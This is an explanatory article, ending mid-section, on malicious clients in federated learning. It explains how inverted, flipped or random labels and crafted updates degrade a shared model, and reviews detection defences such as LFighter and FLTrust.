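# Malicious clients in federated learning: detecting, deterring and holding to account those who train on inverted or random labels

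## What is federated learning, and how can a client falsify its labels?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Text typed on phones is useful for training a model to predict the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method for records that privacy law makes hard to pool.

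A model that learns to classify needs labels, which are the right answers for its training examples, such as "this scan shows a tumour" or "this payment was fraud". In federated learning, the examples and labels stay with the client. This is a weakness because nobody else can check whether the labels are true.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. Each round has four steps:

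1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
2. Each client goes through its own labelled examples one or more times and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on them.
3. Each client returns its new weights. The difference between these and the weights it received is the client's update.
4. The server combines what it has received into a new global model.

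For the last step McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, or FedAvg, which is still the standard rule:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights that client k returns, nₖ for the number of examples it holds, and n for the total across all clients in the round.

Three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients might train a model with a single weight, currently 0.50. After local training, they return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70. FedAvg averages these values in proportion to patient numbers, so the new global weight is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60. This is higher than the plain average of 0.57 because the hospital that returned the highest value has 60% of the patients. The server can get the same result by averaging the updates, +0.10, −0.10 and +0.20, in the same proportions and adding that average, +0.10, to 0.50.

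Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks can produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two networks that read handwritten digits and had started from different random weights. When both networks started from the same weights, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of a round.

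FedAvg weights each client by the number of examples it holds, regardless of the quality of their labels. McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that send corrupted updates as one of several practical problems outside the scope of their paper.

### Phones and institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of deployment, cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device federation draws on millions of phones or more, of which 50 to 5,000 typically take part in a round. The server does not address phones individually, and most of the phones in each round are likely to be new. A cross-silo federation has between two and about a hundred organisations, each identified by name, and most take part in every round.

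One bad client has more influence among a few institutions than among thousands of phones. Ten hospitals of equal size each supply a tenth of the average. When Google trains keyboard models with 6,500 phones per round, each phone supplies about 0.015% of the average if all hold equal amounts of data. Each phone also takes part in few rounds. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, calculate that under Google's older system no phone could have joined more than eight of the first 5,000 rounds for an English model. A phone therefore builds up much less of a track record than an institution that takes part in every round.

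Systems also differ in what the server can read. In Google's older system, phones computed updates, and the server could read each one it received. Google therefore used secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Daly and colleagues describe a replacement, now in production, in which phones upload encrypted training examples that only secure hardware running a published program can decrypt. The people who run the training can tell which uploads enter a round but cannot read them. The original conception of federated learning did not allow examples to leave the phone, but Google's researchers now define the field by clients' control over their data and how it is used. By design, neither system lets the operator inspect one phone's contribution.

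Institutions tend to rely on trust and contracts. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 researchers, software providers and staff of client organisations. Every deployment they found had a single trusted coordinator, and every interviewee's project ran under legal contracts, which can set out the training procedure, expectations about the data and penalties for violations. Some interviewees were working on encryption or on adding noise to protect privacy. Others said their projects did not need such protections, and one platform developer said its federations used none at the time. Without them, the coordinator can read each institution's update and knows who sent it.

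### Inverted, flipped and random labels

Suppose a clinic holds six patients' fasting blood sugar readings and labels each patient 1 for diabetic or 0 for not diabetic. It can falsify those labels in several ways without changing the readings.

| Patient | Blood sugar (mmol/l) | True label | Inverted | Flipped, 1 to 0 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
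| C | 5.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 7.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 8.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 11.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Label inversion replaces every label with its opposite, so the data still hold all the information about who is diabetic. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and turns the total into a probability. Fitting it to inverted labels gives exactly the same weights as fitting it to the true labels, but with their signs reversed.

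With more than two classes, a label has no single opposite, so researchers pick a fixed rule. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) changes class c to C − c − 1, where C is the number of classes, so among the ten digits 0 becomes 9 and 3 becomes 6. If the number of classes is odd, this rule leaves the middle class correctly labelled. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) moves every label up by one, so 3 becomes 4 and 9 becomes 0.

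*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes label flipping, a narrower attack in which the client picks a source class and a target class and relabels every example of the source as the target. In the table, the clinic labels its diabetic patients healthy and leaves its healthy patients' labels unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or other clients' data.

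Random labels carry no information about the examples. The last column of the table comes from tossing a coin for each patient, which gets half the labels right on average. Shuffling the true labels among the patients has much the same effect but keeps the proportion of diabetics correct. Flipping and coin-tossing each produce three wrong labels here, but only flipping makes all the errors in the same direction. *BlockFLow* (Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal, 2020) names random and inverted data as the threat and describes a ledger-based system for holding clients to account.

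The literature uses the term "label flipping" loosely. Both 2025 papers with many-class rules call their attack label flipping, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) applies the term to any training examples with incorrect or altered labels. A result for "label flipping" may therefore concern a single pair of classes or the whole label set. It is more useful to classify attacks by aim. A targeted attack makes the model fail on chosen cases, while an untargeted one, such as inverting every label, lowers its accuracy in general. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts deliberate swaps between specific labels as targeted and random shuffling as untargeted.

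According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), false labels are generally easier to detect than subtle changes to the examples themselves, because the label visibly doesn't match the example. But seeing the mismatch requires access to both, and in federated learning only the client has that access.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

A client that falsifies labels and then trains as instructed commits data poisoning. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, define label poisoning as an attack in which an arbitrary fraction of a client's labels is false but the client otherwise follows the protocol. Their example is an organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' mail, where a few hostile users mark spam as legitimate, which they can do without access to the software.

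In model poisoning, the client skips training and writes its update directly, so it can send any numbers at all. Distributed systems researchers call such a participant Byzantine, and most mathematical work on defences assumes this worst case.

Every data-poisoning attack produces a bad update, so a defence that stops all bad updates also stops false labels. A defence against false labels won't necessarily stop every bad update, because a false-label client can send only the updates that its real examples would produce under some labelling. Peng and colleagues prove that, for one simple classifier, this limits how far the client's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model, can stray from the honest one. Avent and colleagues conjectured that data poisoning is weaker than tampering with updates directly, but knew of no formal proof. However, they also noted that far more clients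 may be able to falsify data than to tamper with the software that sends updates.

### Mistakes, free-riders and unusual patients

Clients can submit false labels by accident. Avent and colleagues give the example of a user who taps "not relevant" on a recommendation by mistake. They also describe faults in the software that prepares the data, such as one that inverts the pixels of every image, which the server cannot directly detect. They expect such failures to do less harm than attacks but to happen more often. Institutions can clean their data before training, but they can still introduce errors of their own. Kuo and colleagues heard that partners must first agree on file formats and on what each field is called. A hospital that codes 1 as "healthy" when its partners code it as "ill" would unintentionally invert every label it submits.

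A free-rider instead wants the shared model without doing the work, so it sends something that passes for an update, perhaps after training on made-up data. Doctors who honestly disagree about a borderline scan also produce wrong labels, although no one can be sure which ones are wrong. These cases can look identical at the server, which can't infer intent from an update. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to protect the model, but anyone who wants to impose a fine has to distinguish between them.

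Honest clients also differ from one another, and a client's examples are not a fair sample of the whole population. This is called heterogeneity, or non-IID data in the technical literature. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) splits it into measurable traits, including skewed proportions of labels, very small local datasets and shifts between users or domains. Several practitioners whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed thought of heterogeneity mainly as unequal amounts of data.

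Because clients' data are heterogeneous, some clients are honest outliers, truthful clients whose unusual data make them look like attackers. If a clinic relabels all its diabetic patients as healthy, every label it holds is 0. The same is true of a student health clinic that has seen no diabetics this year. The server could tell the two apart from their patients' blood sugar readings, but neither clinic sends it those readings.

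### Three goals in conflict

A federation guarding against false labels has three goals: to train an accurate model, to identify which client did the harm, and to keep the clients' data private. Even the first two goals do not always go together. A large federation may dilute a few bad updates until they no longer matter, yet never learn who sent them. An institution that expels every suspicious client will eventually expel an honest one with unusual data, and lose the patients whose data would have improved the model most.

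A client's update can reveal its training examples even though the examples never leave the client. McMahan and colleagues noted that for some simple text models, the update reveals exactly which words a user has typed. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates from the server. In a common version, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so that each update looks like noise and the numbers cancel in the total. But the server can then no longer compare one client's update with another's, and Avent and colleagues concluded that this generally makes defences against attacks harder to build.

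Differential privacy protects what a result reveals, whether that result is one client's update or the finished model. It adds random noise so that the presence or absence of any one record makes little difference to what comes out. For a randomised procedure M, any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S, it requires

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

With epsilon (ε) at 0.1, adding or removing a patient can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11. A smaller epsilon means more noise, which reduces accuracy. Some versions of differential privacy protect a client's whole contribution instead of a single record, so the noise hides the contribution that an investigator would want to see.

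Ledgers help identify malicious clients. A ledger is a record that participants can add to but not delete from. Many parties hold copies, so no single party can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program that runs on the ledger. It can hold a deposit from each client and return or keep it according to rules fixed in advance. On a public ledger such as Ethereum, anyone can read every entry, and the entries remain after training ends.

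## How much damage do inverted or random labels do?

If clients hold similar data, a minority that inverts its labels makes the shared model less confident but rarely changes its answers. Random labels do about half as much harm. Both results come from a short calculation that assumes malicious clients hold only a minority of every kind of example. If they hold most examples of one kind, they can reverse the model's answers for that kind.

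### The two-class calculation

Suppose that, among patients with a given set of readings, a proportion p has diabetes. Honest clinics label that proportion 1. Clinics that invert their labels give a 1 to the other patients, a proportion of 1 − p. If inverting clinics hold a share f of all the examples and every clinic sees the same mix of patients, the proportion of 1s in the pooled labels is

q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p

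A learner with unlimited data and a flexible enough model would output q where it should output p. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a more general version of this result, in which the chance of a false label can depend on the true class and the individual example.

A classifier normally answers 1 when the probability is above one half. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what inversion does to that decision:

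q − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

When f is below 0.5, q and p are on the same side of 0.5, so no patient's diagnosis changes and only the model's confidence falls. For example, if f is 0.2 and a patient's true probability p is 0.9, then q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. At f = 0.5, q is 0.5 for every patient, and above that every diagnosis reverses.

Coin-toss labels are 1 half the time whatever the patient's condition, so the pooled proportion becomes (1 − f)p + f/2. The same patient's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.82, a drop of 0.08, compared with 0.16 under inversion. Random labels never reverse a diagnosis, because they only dilute the true labels.

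| Share of examples with false labels | Output if inverted (true p = 0.9) | Output if random (true p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Flipping labels in only one direction, by contrast, shifts the model's decision threshold. If the malicious clinics relabel only their diabetic patients as healthy, q is (1 − f)p, and the model answers 1 only when p is above 1/(2(1 − f)). At f = 0.2 that threshold is 0.625, so a patient with a true probability of 0.6 gets 0.48, and the model classifies them as healthy. One-way flipping can therefore change borderline answers even when very few clients do it.

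A federation combines models, not labels, but logistic regression gives nearly the same result. It calculates the probability of a 1 as σ(w·x), where x stands for the patient's features, w for the weights and σ(z) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the weights −w give each inverted label exactly the probability that w gives the true one, which is why training on inverted labels reverses the signs of the weights. Averaging the two kinds of model then gives

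(1 − f)w + f(−w) = (1 − 2f)w

Every weight shrinks by the same factor, and the boundary between the two diagnoses stays where it was. For the patient at 0.9, w·x is about 2.20. With f at 0.2, it falls to 1.32, a probability of 0.79. This is slightly higher than the 0.74 from fitting one model to the pooled labels, because averaging finished models is not quite the same. FedAvg with short local training and many rounds comes closer to the pooled result.

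### Where the calculation breaks down

The first problem is sample size. As q approaches one half, a learner needs more examples to tell whether q is above or below it. The number needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the fraction of labels inverted. With 20% of labels inverted, the learner needs about 2.8 times as many examples as with none inverted, and with 40%, 25 times as many. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found a similar pattern in neural networks, which could learn despite almost any amount of noise if they had enough correct labels. The number required rose slightly faster than the ratio of false to correct labels. A federation of a few small clinics may not have enough correct labels.

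Rare conditions are a second difficulty. If 5% of patients have a disease and clinics with a fifth of the data invert their labels, 23% of the pooled labels are positive, and only about one in six of those positives is genuine. Screening programmes also often use thresholds well below one half. If a programme refers every patient whose risk is above 10% and f is 0.2, it refers everybody, because q cannot be lower than 0.2. The model still ranks patients correctly by risk, but its probabilities are useless until they are recalibrated.

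With more than two classes, random labels are much less harmful than a fixed wrong rule. If half the clients label images of ten digits at random, a clear 3 still gets the correct label 55% of the time and each wrong label only 5% of the time. A rule that labels every 3 as a 6 puts all the errors on one label, which becomes as common as the correct one when half the labels are false.

*FedSIR* (2026) trained ten clients, three of which had labels replaced at random. FedAvg reached 60.7% accuracy when all ten were clean, 57.4% when those three had 30% false labels, and 53.1% when they had 90%. Leaving out the three noisy clients gave 56.7%, so much of the loss came from lacking their correct labels. Accuracy can fall further when errors favour particular wrong classes. In one test on eye scans, *OCT-FedSIR* (2026) found that FedAvg's accuracy fell from 95.3% at a noise rate of 40% to 80.8%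 at 50% and 34.3% at 60%. Accuracy declined more gradually in the two other settings reported, reaching 62% and 73% at a noise rate of 60%.

*Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) used news articles to compare random label noise with noise that swaps labels between fixed pairs of classes. With random noise rates of up to 40%, FedAvg scored 63.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure of classification quality. It scored 59.6 with pair swaps over the same range of rates, and 58.8 with random noise of up to 80%. Swapping labels in pairs therefore lowered the score about as much as doubling the maximum rate of random noise. The paper also found mistakes by human annotators easier to handle than artificial noise, so careless clients may do less harm than these simulations suggest.

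Neural networks also complicate the averaging argument. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same relation between p and q for networks trained to convergence with one family of objectives, but a large network trained on limited data can memorise individual false labels. A network can also reverse its output by changing only the signs of its last layer's parameters, so an average of honest and inverted networks isn't simply a shrunken copy of the honest one.

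Heterogeneity in clients' data undermines the calculation most, because it makes f vary between kinds of example. A children's clinic might hold 2% of a federation's records but 80% of its records of children. If it inverts its labels, f is 0.02 overall but 0.8 for children, and the model learns the inverted labels for them. Heterogeneity also makes the harm harder to measure. When clients have very different data, their models diverge during local training, and *Poison to Detect* (2025) argues that this drift can reduce accuracy more than the false labels do.

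### Circles relabelled as donuts

A recent experiment shows that the share of malicious clients can differ greatly from the share of false labels, which is the one that matters. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a model to recognise ten kinds of sketch, including circles and donuts, for a summer school held in Paris in October 2026. They took a network pretrained on photographs and trained it centrally on 40,000 sketches, after which it classified 97.5% of test sketches correctly. They then froze everything except the last layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters, and trained that layer with FedAvg.

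The federation had ten clients with between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches each. Each client's sketches covered seven to ten classes, in very unequal proportions. Perifanis and Pavlidis chose sketches for the clients that were difficult for the starting model. All ten clients took part in each of the 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled every circle in their training data as a donut, left their other labels unchanged and trained as instructed. The attack success rate was the share of 500 correctly labelled test circles that the final model classified as donuts.

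| Malicious clients | Their share of all training sketches | Circles relabelled | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 of 1,381 (0%) | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 31 (2.2%) | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 888 (64.3%) | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 296 (21.4%) | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 1,381 (100%) | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Five malicious clients who held half the training data had no measurable effect. The final model mistook three of the 500 circles for donuts, the same number as without an attack. Three malicious clients did much more damage. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients at random for each test, and the group of three happened to include clients with many circles.

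They attribute the result to FedAvg, which, with a frozen network, roughly minimises the error on all the clients' pooled data. The model's label for a typical circle therefore depends on whether most circles in the pool are labelled "circle" or "donut". The five malicious clients also held nearly 5,900 other sketches, all correctly labelled, which helped to train the model. The number of malicious clients affected the result only through the number of circles they held.

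When 64.3% of circles were relabelled, the attack success rate was only 12.6% after 50 rounds, although by the same reasoning most test circles should eventually have been classified as donuts. The rate was still rising, from 11.8% at round 40, so the experiment doesn't show where it would have settled. When all the circles carried false labels, it passed 80% by round 7. With three malicious clients, the honest clients' circles offset much of the change in every round, and the starting model had already learned from thousands of correctly labelled circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis add that 403 of the 500 test circles had been in the original training data, which may have made them harder to flip.

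The tests also don't locate the tipping point, because none fell between 21.4% and 64.3% of circles. Each configuration ran only once, so the smaller differences in accuracy may be due to chance. However, the gap between 0.6% and 12.6% is 60 test images, and the ordering matches the theory. The attack was also easy to contain. FLTrust, a defence that uses a small clean dataset on the server, reduced the 12.6% to 0.8%.

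Overall accuracy reflected little of the damage. Circles make up a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying nearly all of them lowered overall accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the attack by three clients lowered it by about one. In a model with a hundred classes, misclassifying every example of one class would lower accuracy by about a point.

Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a backdoor, in which malicious clients take a fifth of their training sketches, choosing only ones that aren't donuts, add a small white pattern to them and label them as donuts. With five malicious clients, the final model classified 31.3% of sketches with the pattern as donuts, although only 10% of the training sketches carried it. Honest clients had correctly labelled circles to counteract the mislabelled ones, but they had no sketches with the pattern. A backdoor can therefore work even if malicious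 clients don't hold most of the sketches in any class.

Rare examples are vulnerable for the same reason. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which attacks on unusual inputs worked best when the attacker held most of those inputs, and became less effective as honest clients held more. A hospital that is the only member of its federation to treat a certain disease would hold most of the examples of that disease without having planned to.

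The class that receives the false labels can suffer as well. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied models that generate an image for a requested label. If a share α of clients relabel all their 3s as 2s, and Π₃ and Π₂ are the true proportions of the two digits, the proportion of "2" examples that are really 3s is

β = αΠ₃ / (Π₂ + αΠ₃)

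With 30% of clients malicious and the two digits equally common, 23% of the examples labelled 2 are 3s (β = 0.23). If 3s are three times as common as 2s, the figure is 47%. Shah and Ghosh also argue that such attacks are hard to detect because the generated 2s should drift from real ones only in proportion to β². Their measurements fit this poorly. On handwritten characters, the difference between generated and real images jumped from 0.4 without an attack to 39.9 at a β of 0.09, then fell to 30.9 at 0.23.

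### How many clients can an attacker control?

Early research on label flipping reported serious damage from a minority of clients, even with evenly distributed data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* divided standard image collections at random among 50 participants, five of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. When malicious participants relabelled dogs as cats, the share of dog pictures the model recognised (its recall for dogs) fell by 3 percentage points with 4% of participants malicious, 8 points with 10%, 25 with 20% and 50 with 30%. With 40% malicious, the model recognised no dogs. These figures are averages over ten runs.

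The model therefore failed completely before false labels were in the majority. Part of the reason is that dogs and cats look alike. If a picture has a probability d of being a dog and c of being a cat, and a share f of dogs are labelled "cat", then "dog" is the more likely label in the pooled data only if (1 − 2f)d is greater than c. At f = 0.4, the picture has to be more than five times as likely to be a dog as a cat, and many blurry photographs don't meet that condition.

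Selecting only five participants per round increases the damage, because malicious participants can be a majority in a round even when they are a minority in the federation. With 20 malicious participants out of 50, at least three of the five are malicious in about 31% of rounds. Damage from a late round may also remain in the finished model. When the last round included a malicious participant, recall for the attacked class was on average 12 points lower on photographs and 24 points lower on pictures of clothing than when it included none. Poisoning that stopped before round 75 usually left no lasting effect, because honest training in later rounds repaired the model.

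The harm was mostly confined to the attacked class. In tests on photographs with 10% of participants malicious, recall for that class fell by about 6 points, while the combined change across the eight uninvolved classes was at most 0.34 points. With 40% malicious, recall for dogs was zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that no attacker could control the phones of a quarter of a popular app's users. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so a quarter would be 250 million devices. They judged that an attacker might realistically corrupt the data on up to 0.1% of clients, or take over the software on up to 0.01%. They simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round, and used attacks meant to lower overall accuracy.

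| Task | Accuracy without attack | False labels, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The figures for handwritten characters may be unreliable, because the same paper's detailed results give different losses, about 5 points for false labels and 2 for crafted updates. False labels did limited harm on either set of figures. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the server samples clients. If one client in a thousand is malicious and 50 clients take part in each round, about 95% of rounds contain no malicious client, and honest training in those rounds can undo the damage.

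Even these losses required implausible amounts of data. Each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while honest clients averaged about 20 handwritten characters or 50 photographs. In a federation of 1,000 clients with 50 photographs each, a client with 50,000 would hold as many as all the others combined. With more realistic amounts, the effect on these two tasks was negligible. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommended limiting the size of each client's dataset.

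Such a limit is easy to implement, and it also restrains clients that overstate the size of their datasets to gain influence, an attack that Xie and colleagues describe. But among hospitals, a strict limit would reduce the influence of the largest honest hospital, which may have the best data. A limit also doesn't help if a small client holds most of the examples of a rare class.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that false labels have no effect in federations of institutions. They simulated 50 organisations and corrupted the data of a small percentage of the individual users, sometimes spread across all the organisations and sometimes concentrated in a few, much like a bank with some dishonest customers. The study did not test a federation of ten hospitals in which one inverts every label and so supplies a tenth of the data, or most of the data on one disease. They considered it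 unlikely that an attacker could take over an institution's systems, since institutions have contracts and professionally maintained software. These safeguards are reasons to expect few attacks, but they do not reduce the harm if one happens, and they offer little protection against an honest coding error.

The two studies are compatible because one measured recall for a single attacked class with 2% to 50% of participants malicious, and the other measured overall accuracy with 0.1% malicious. The operator of a federation of phones can usually ignore a few clients with inverted labels because there are so many others. A federation of hospitals has far fewer clients, so its operator needs to check which hospitals hold the data for each class.

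Later work has challenged the optimistic view of federated learning on phones, though mostly with other kinds of attack. *BadSampler* (2024) set out to build an attack that works in Shejwalkar and colleagues' realistic settings. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image tasks. Their label flipping was targeted, and on average across the defences it succeeded on 26.6% of the attacked digits and 9.1% of the attacked photographs. Overall accuracy fell by less than 4 points on digits and about 1 point on photographs. These results support the finding that label flipping barely affects overall accuracy, but also show that it can damage the chosen class even when a defence is in place.

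### When clients write their own updates

Model poisoning can do far more harm than false labels, because a server that simply averages updates puts no limit on their size. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, without a defence, a single client that crafted its own update could ruin the global model in any round for which the server selected it. On shopping records, crafted updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy by 9 points, while false labels from ten times as many clients lowered it by 0.1. When the share of malicious clients was realistic, simple defences removed most of the extra damage. With a cap on the size of each update, no attack they tried lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

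The gap between label flipping and crafted attacks remains wide in federations with more malicious clients. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, seven of the eight crafted attacks lowered average accuracy on digits from 95% to between 56% and 67%, even though the averages include runs with every defence. On photographs the effect ranged from 1 to 21 points. The comparison somewhat understates the damage from label flipping, which targets one class rather than overall accuracy, but a model that misreads a third or more of all digits is much more damaged than one that sometimes confuses two of them.

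The harm from crafted updates also rises steeply with the number of clients sending them. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients, with 1% taking part in each round, and tested an attack that malicious clients can carry out without coordinating. Against one published defence, the paper's measure of lost accuracy was 22.5 when 5% of clients were malicious. It rose to 73.2 at 20%, leaving the model almost unusable. One malicious hospital in a federation of twenty would make up 5% of clients, although that share is 500 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones with compromised software.

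## Can the server recognise false labels from a client's update?

A server that can read each client's update can often recognise false labels, because training on them shifts the last layer of the model in the opposite direction from training on true ones. This effect becomes easier to see as the model improves. However, it shows only that a client's labels disagree with the current model, which can also happen when the client is honest.

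### What a false label does to the output layer

A neural network that classifies examples ends in an output layer, which has one set of weights for each class. The earlier layers turn an example into a list of features, h, and the output layer turns the features into a probability for each class. Training moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. For the weights of class c, the gradient over a client's n examples is

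g(c) = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ(c) − yᵢ(c)) · hᵢ

Here pᵢ(c) is the probability the model assigns to class c for example i, and yᵢ(c) is 1 if the client labelled example i as c and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model gives a sketch of a circle a probability of 0.9 for "circle" and 0.08 for "donut". If the client labels it "circle", the coefficient for the circle weights is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training makes the model slightly more confident. If the client labels it "donut", the coefficient is 0.9 − 0 = +0.9, which moves the same weights in the opposite direction by nine times as much. For the donut weights, the coefficient is +0.08 with the true label and −0.92 with the false one.

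| Model's probability for the true class | Coefficient, true label | Coefficient, false label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

The two coefficients always differ by exactly 1, but the honest client's coefficient shrinks as the model learns. Early in training, honest clients also send large updates for every class, which makes the false labels hard to detect. Later, honest clients' updates become small, while those from false-label clients stay large.

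An update averages over all of a client's examples, but the effect of false labels still shows in the average. Suppose a client has ten circles and 90 other sketches, and the model gives each of the others a 0.01 chance of being a circle. If all the client's labels are true, the average coefficient for the circle weights is (10 × −0.1 + 90 × 0.01)/100 = −0.001. If it relabels its circles, the average is +0.099. Clients usually take many training steps before sending an update, so a real update follows this pattern only approximately.

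Random labels leave a similar trace. With ten classes and a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.9, a random label gives that class an average coefficient of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The nine wrong classes average about −0.09 each, so no pair of classes stands out. With two classes and labels chosen by coin toss, the true class's coefficient averages 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, showed that the rest of a large network can easily hide this trace from a server that compares whole updates. They had one client train a network of about 11 million parameters on photographs twice, once with true labels and once with its cats labelled as dogs. The two whole updates were almost the same size, and the angle between them was 0.41°. The angle was 115° in the output weights for cats and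 dogs, where the update from false labels was nearly three times as large, and 18° in the output weights for the other classes.

### Grouping clients by their last layer

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, the 2020 study that relabelled dogs as cats, also proposed an early detector. The server picks a class that is a likely target for an attacker. Over many rounds, it collects from each update only the changes to that class's output weights. It then plots each update as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If the likely target is unknown, the server repeats the procedure for every class.

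When 2% to 20% of participants were malicious, their updates formed a visibly separate cluster. The detector needs no clean data, and it worked on updates pooled from 190 rounds, even though the model changed a great deal over those rounds. But its output is a plot, so someone still has to decide which cluster is malicious. The tests also gave every participant a random sample of the same data. When Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, tried the method on clients with very different data, the honest updates varied so much that the malicious ones no longer stood out.

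The detector that Jebreel and colleagues proposed, known as LFighter, makes the decision automatically. In each round the server takes four steps:

1. It adds up the size of all clients' gradients for each class's output weights and takes the two largest totals as the suspected source and target classes.
2. It extracts those two classes' gradients from each update and uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to split the clients into two groups.
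3. It measures each group's spread by finding every member's largest angle to another member and averaging these angles. It multiplies the spread by the group's share of the clients.
4. It discards the group with the lower score and applies FedAvg to the rest.

A group of 70 clients with a spread of 100° would score 70, and a group of 30 with a spread of 40° would score 12, so the server would discard the second group. The rule assumes that attackers are fewer than honest clients, or at least that their updates are more alike because they share an aim.

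Jebreel and colleagues tested LFighter on digits, photographs and film reviews with up to 50% of clients malicious. When photographs were spread unevenly across clients and 40% of clients were malicious, accuracy for the attacked class varied during training by 15% of its mean under LFighter and 28% under FedAvg. Without attackers, the two methods were equally stable.

K-means always returns two groups here, so the server discards some clients in every round, even if all of them are honest. Being excluded once is therefore not evidence that a client did anything wrong. The model loses little when the remaining clients hold similar data.

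For federations where each client holds only one class, Jebreel and colleagues use a different clustering method that can find any number of groups. If two groups push hardest on the same class, the server discards the smaller one. It also discards any client that fits no group. These rules can catch a lone attacker, but they would also discard a hospital that is the only one in its federation treating a particular disease.

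### Comparing updates with a clean dataset

Clustering can show that clients disagree, but the server needs some other assumption to decide which side is right. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave it a reference of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, called a root set, and trains on it in every round just as a client would. It then compares the direction of each client's update uᵢ with that of its own update u₀:

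sᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

The cosine is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. An update that points away from the server's therefore scores zero. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them in proportion to their scores:

u = Σᵢ sᵢ · (‖u₀‖ / ‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

The rescaling stops a client from gaining influence by sending a very large update. Unlike FedAvg, the formula does not weight clients by how many examples they claim to hold.

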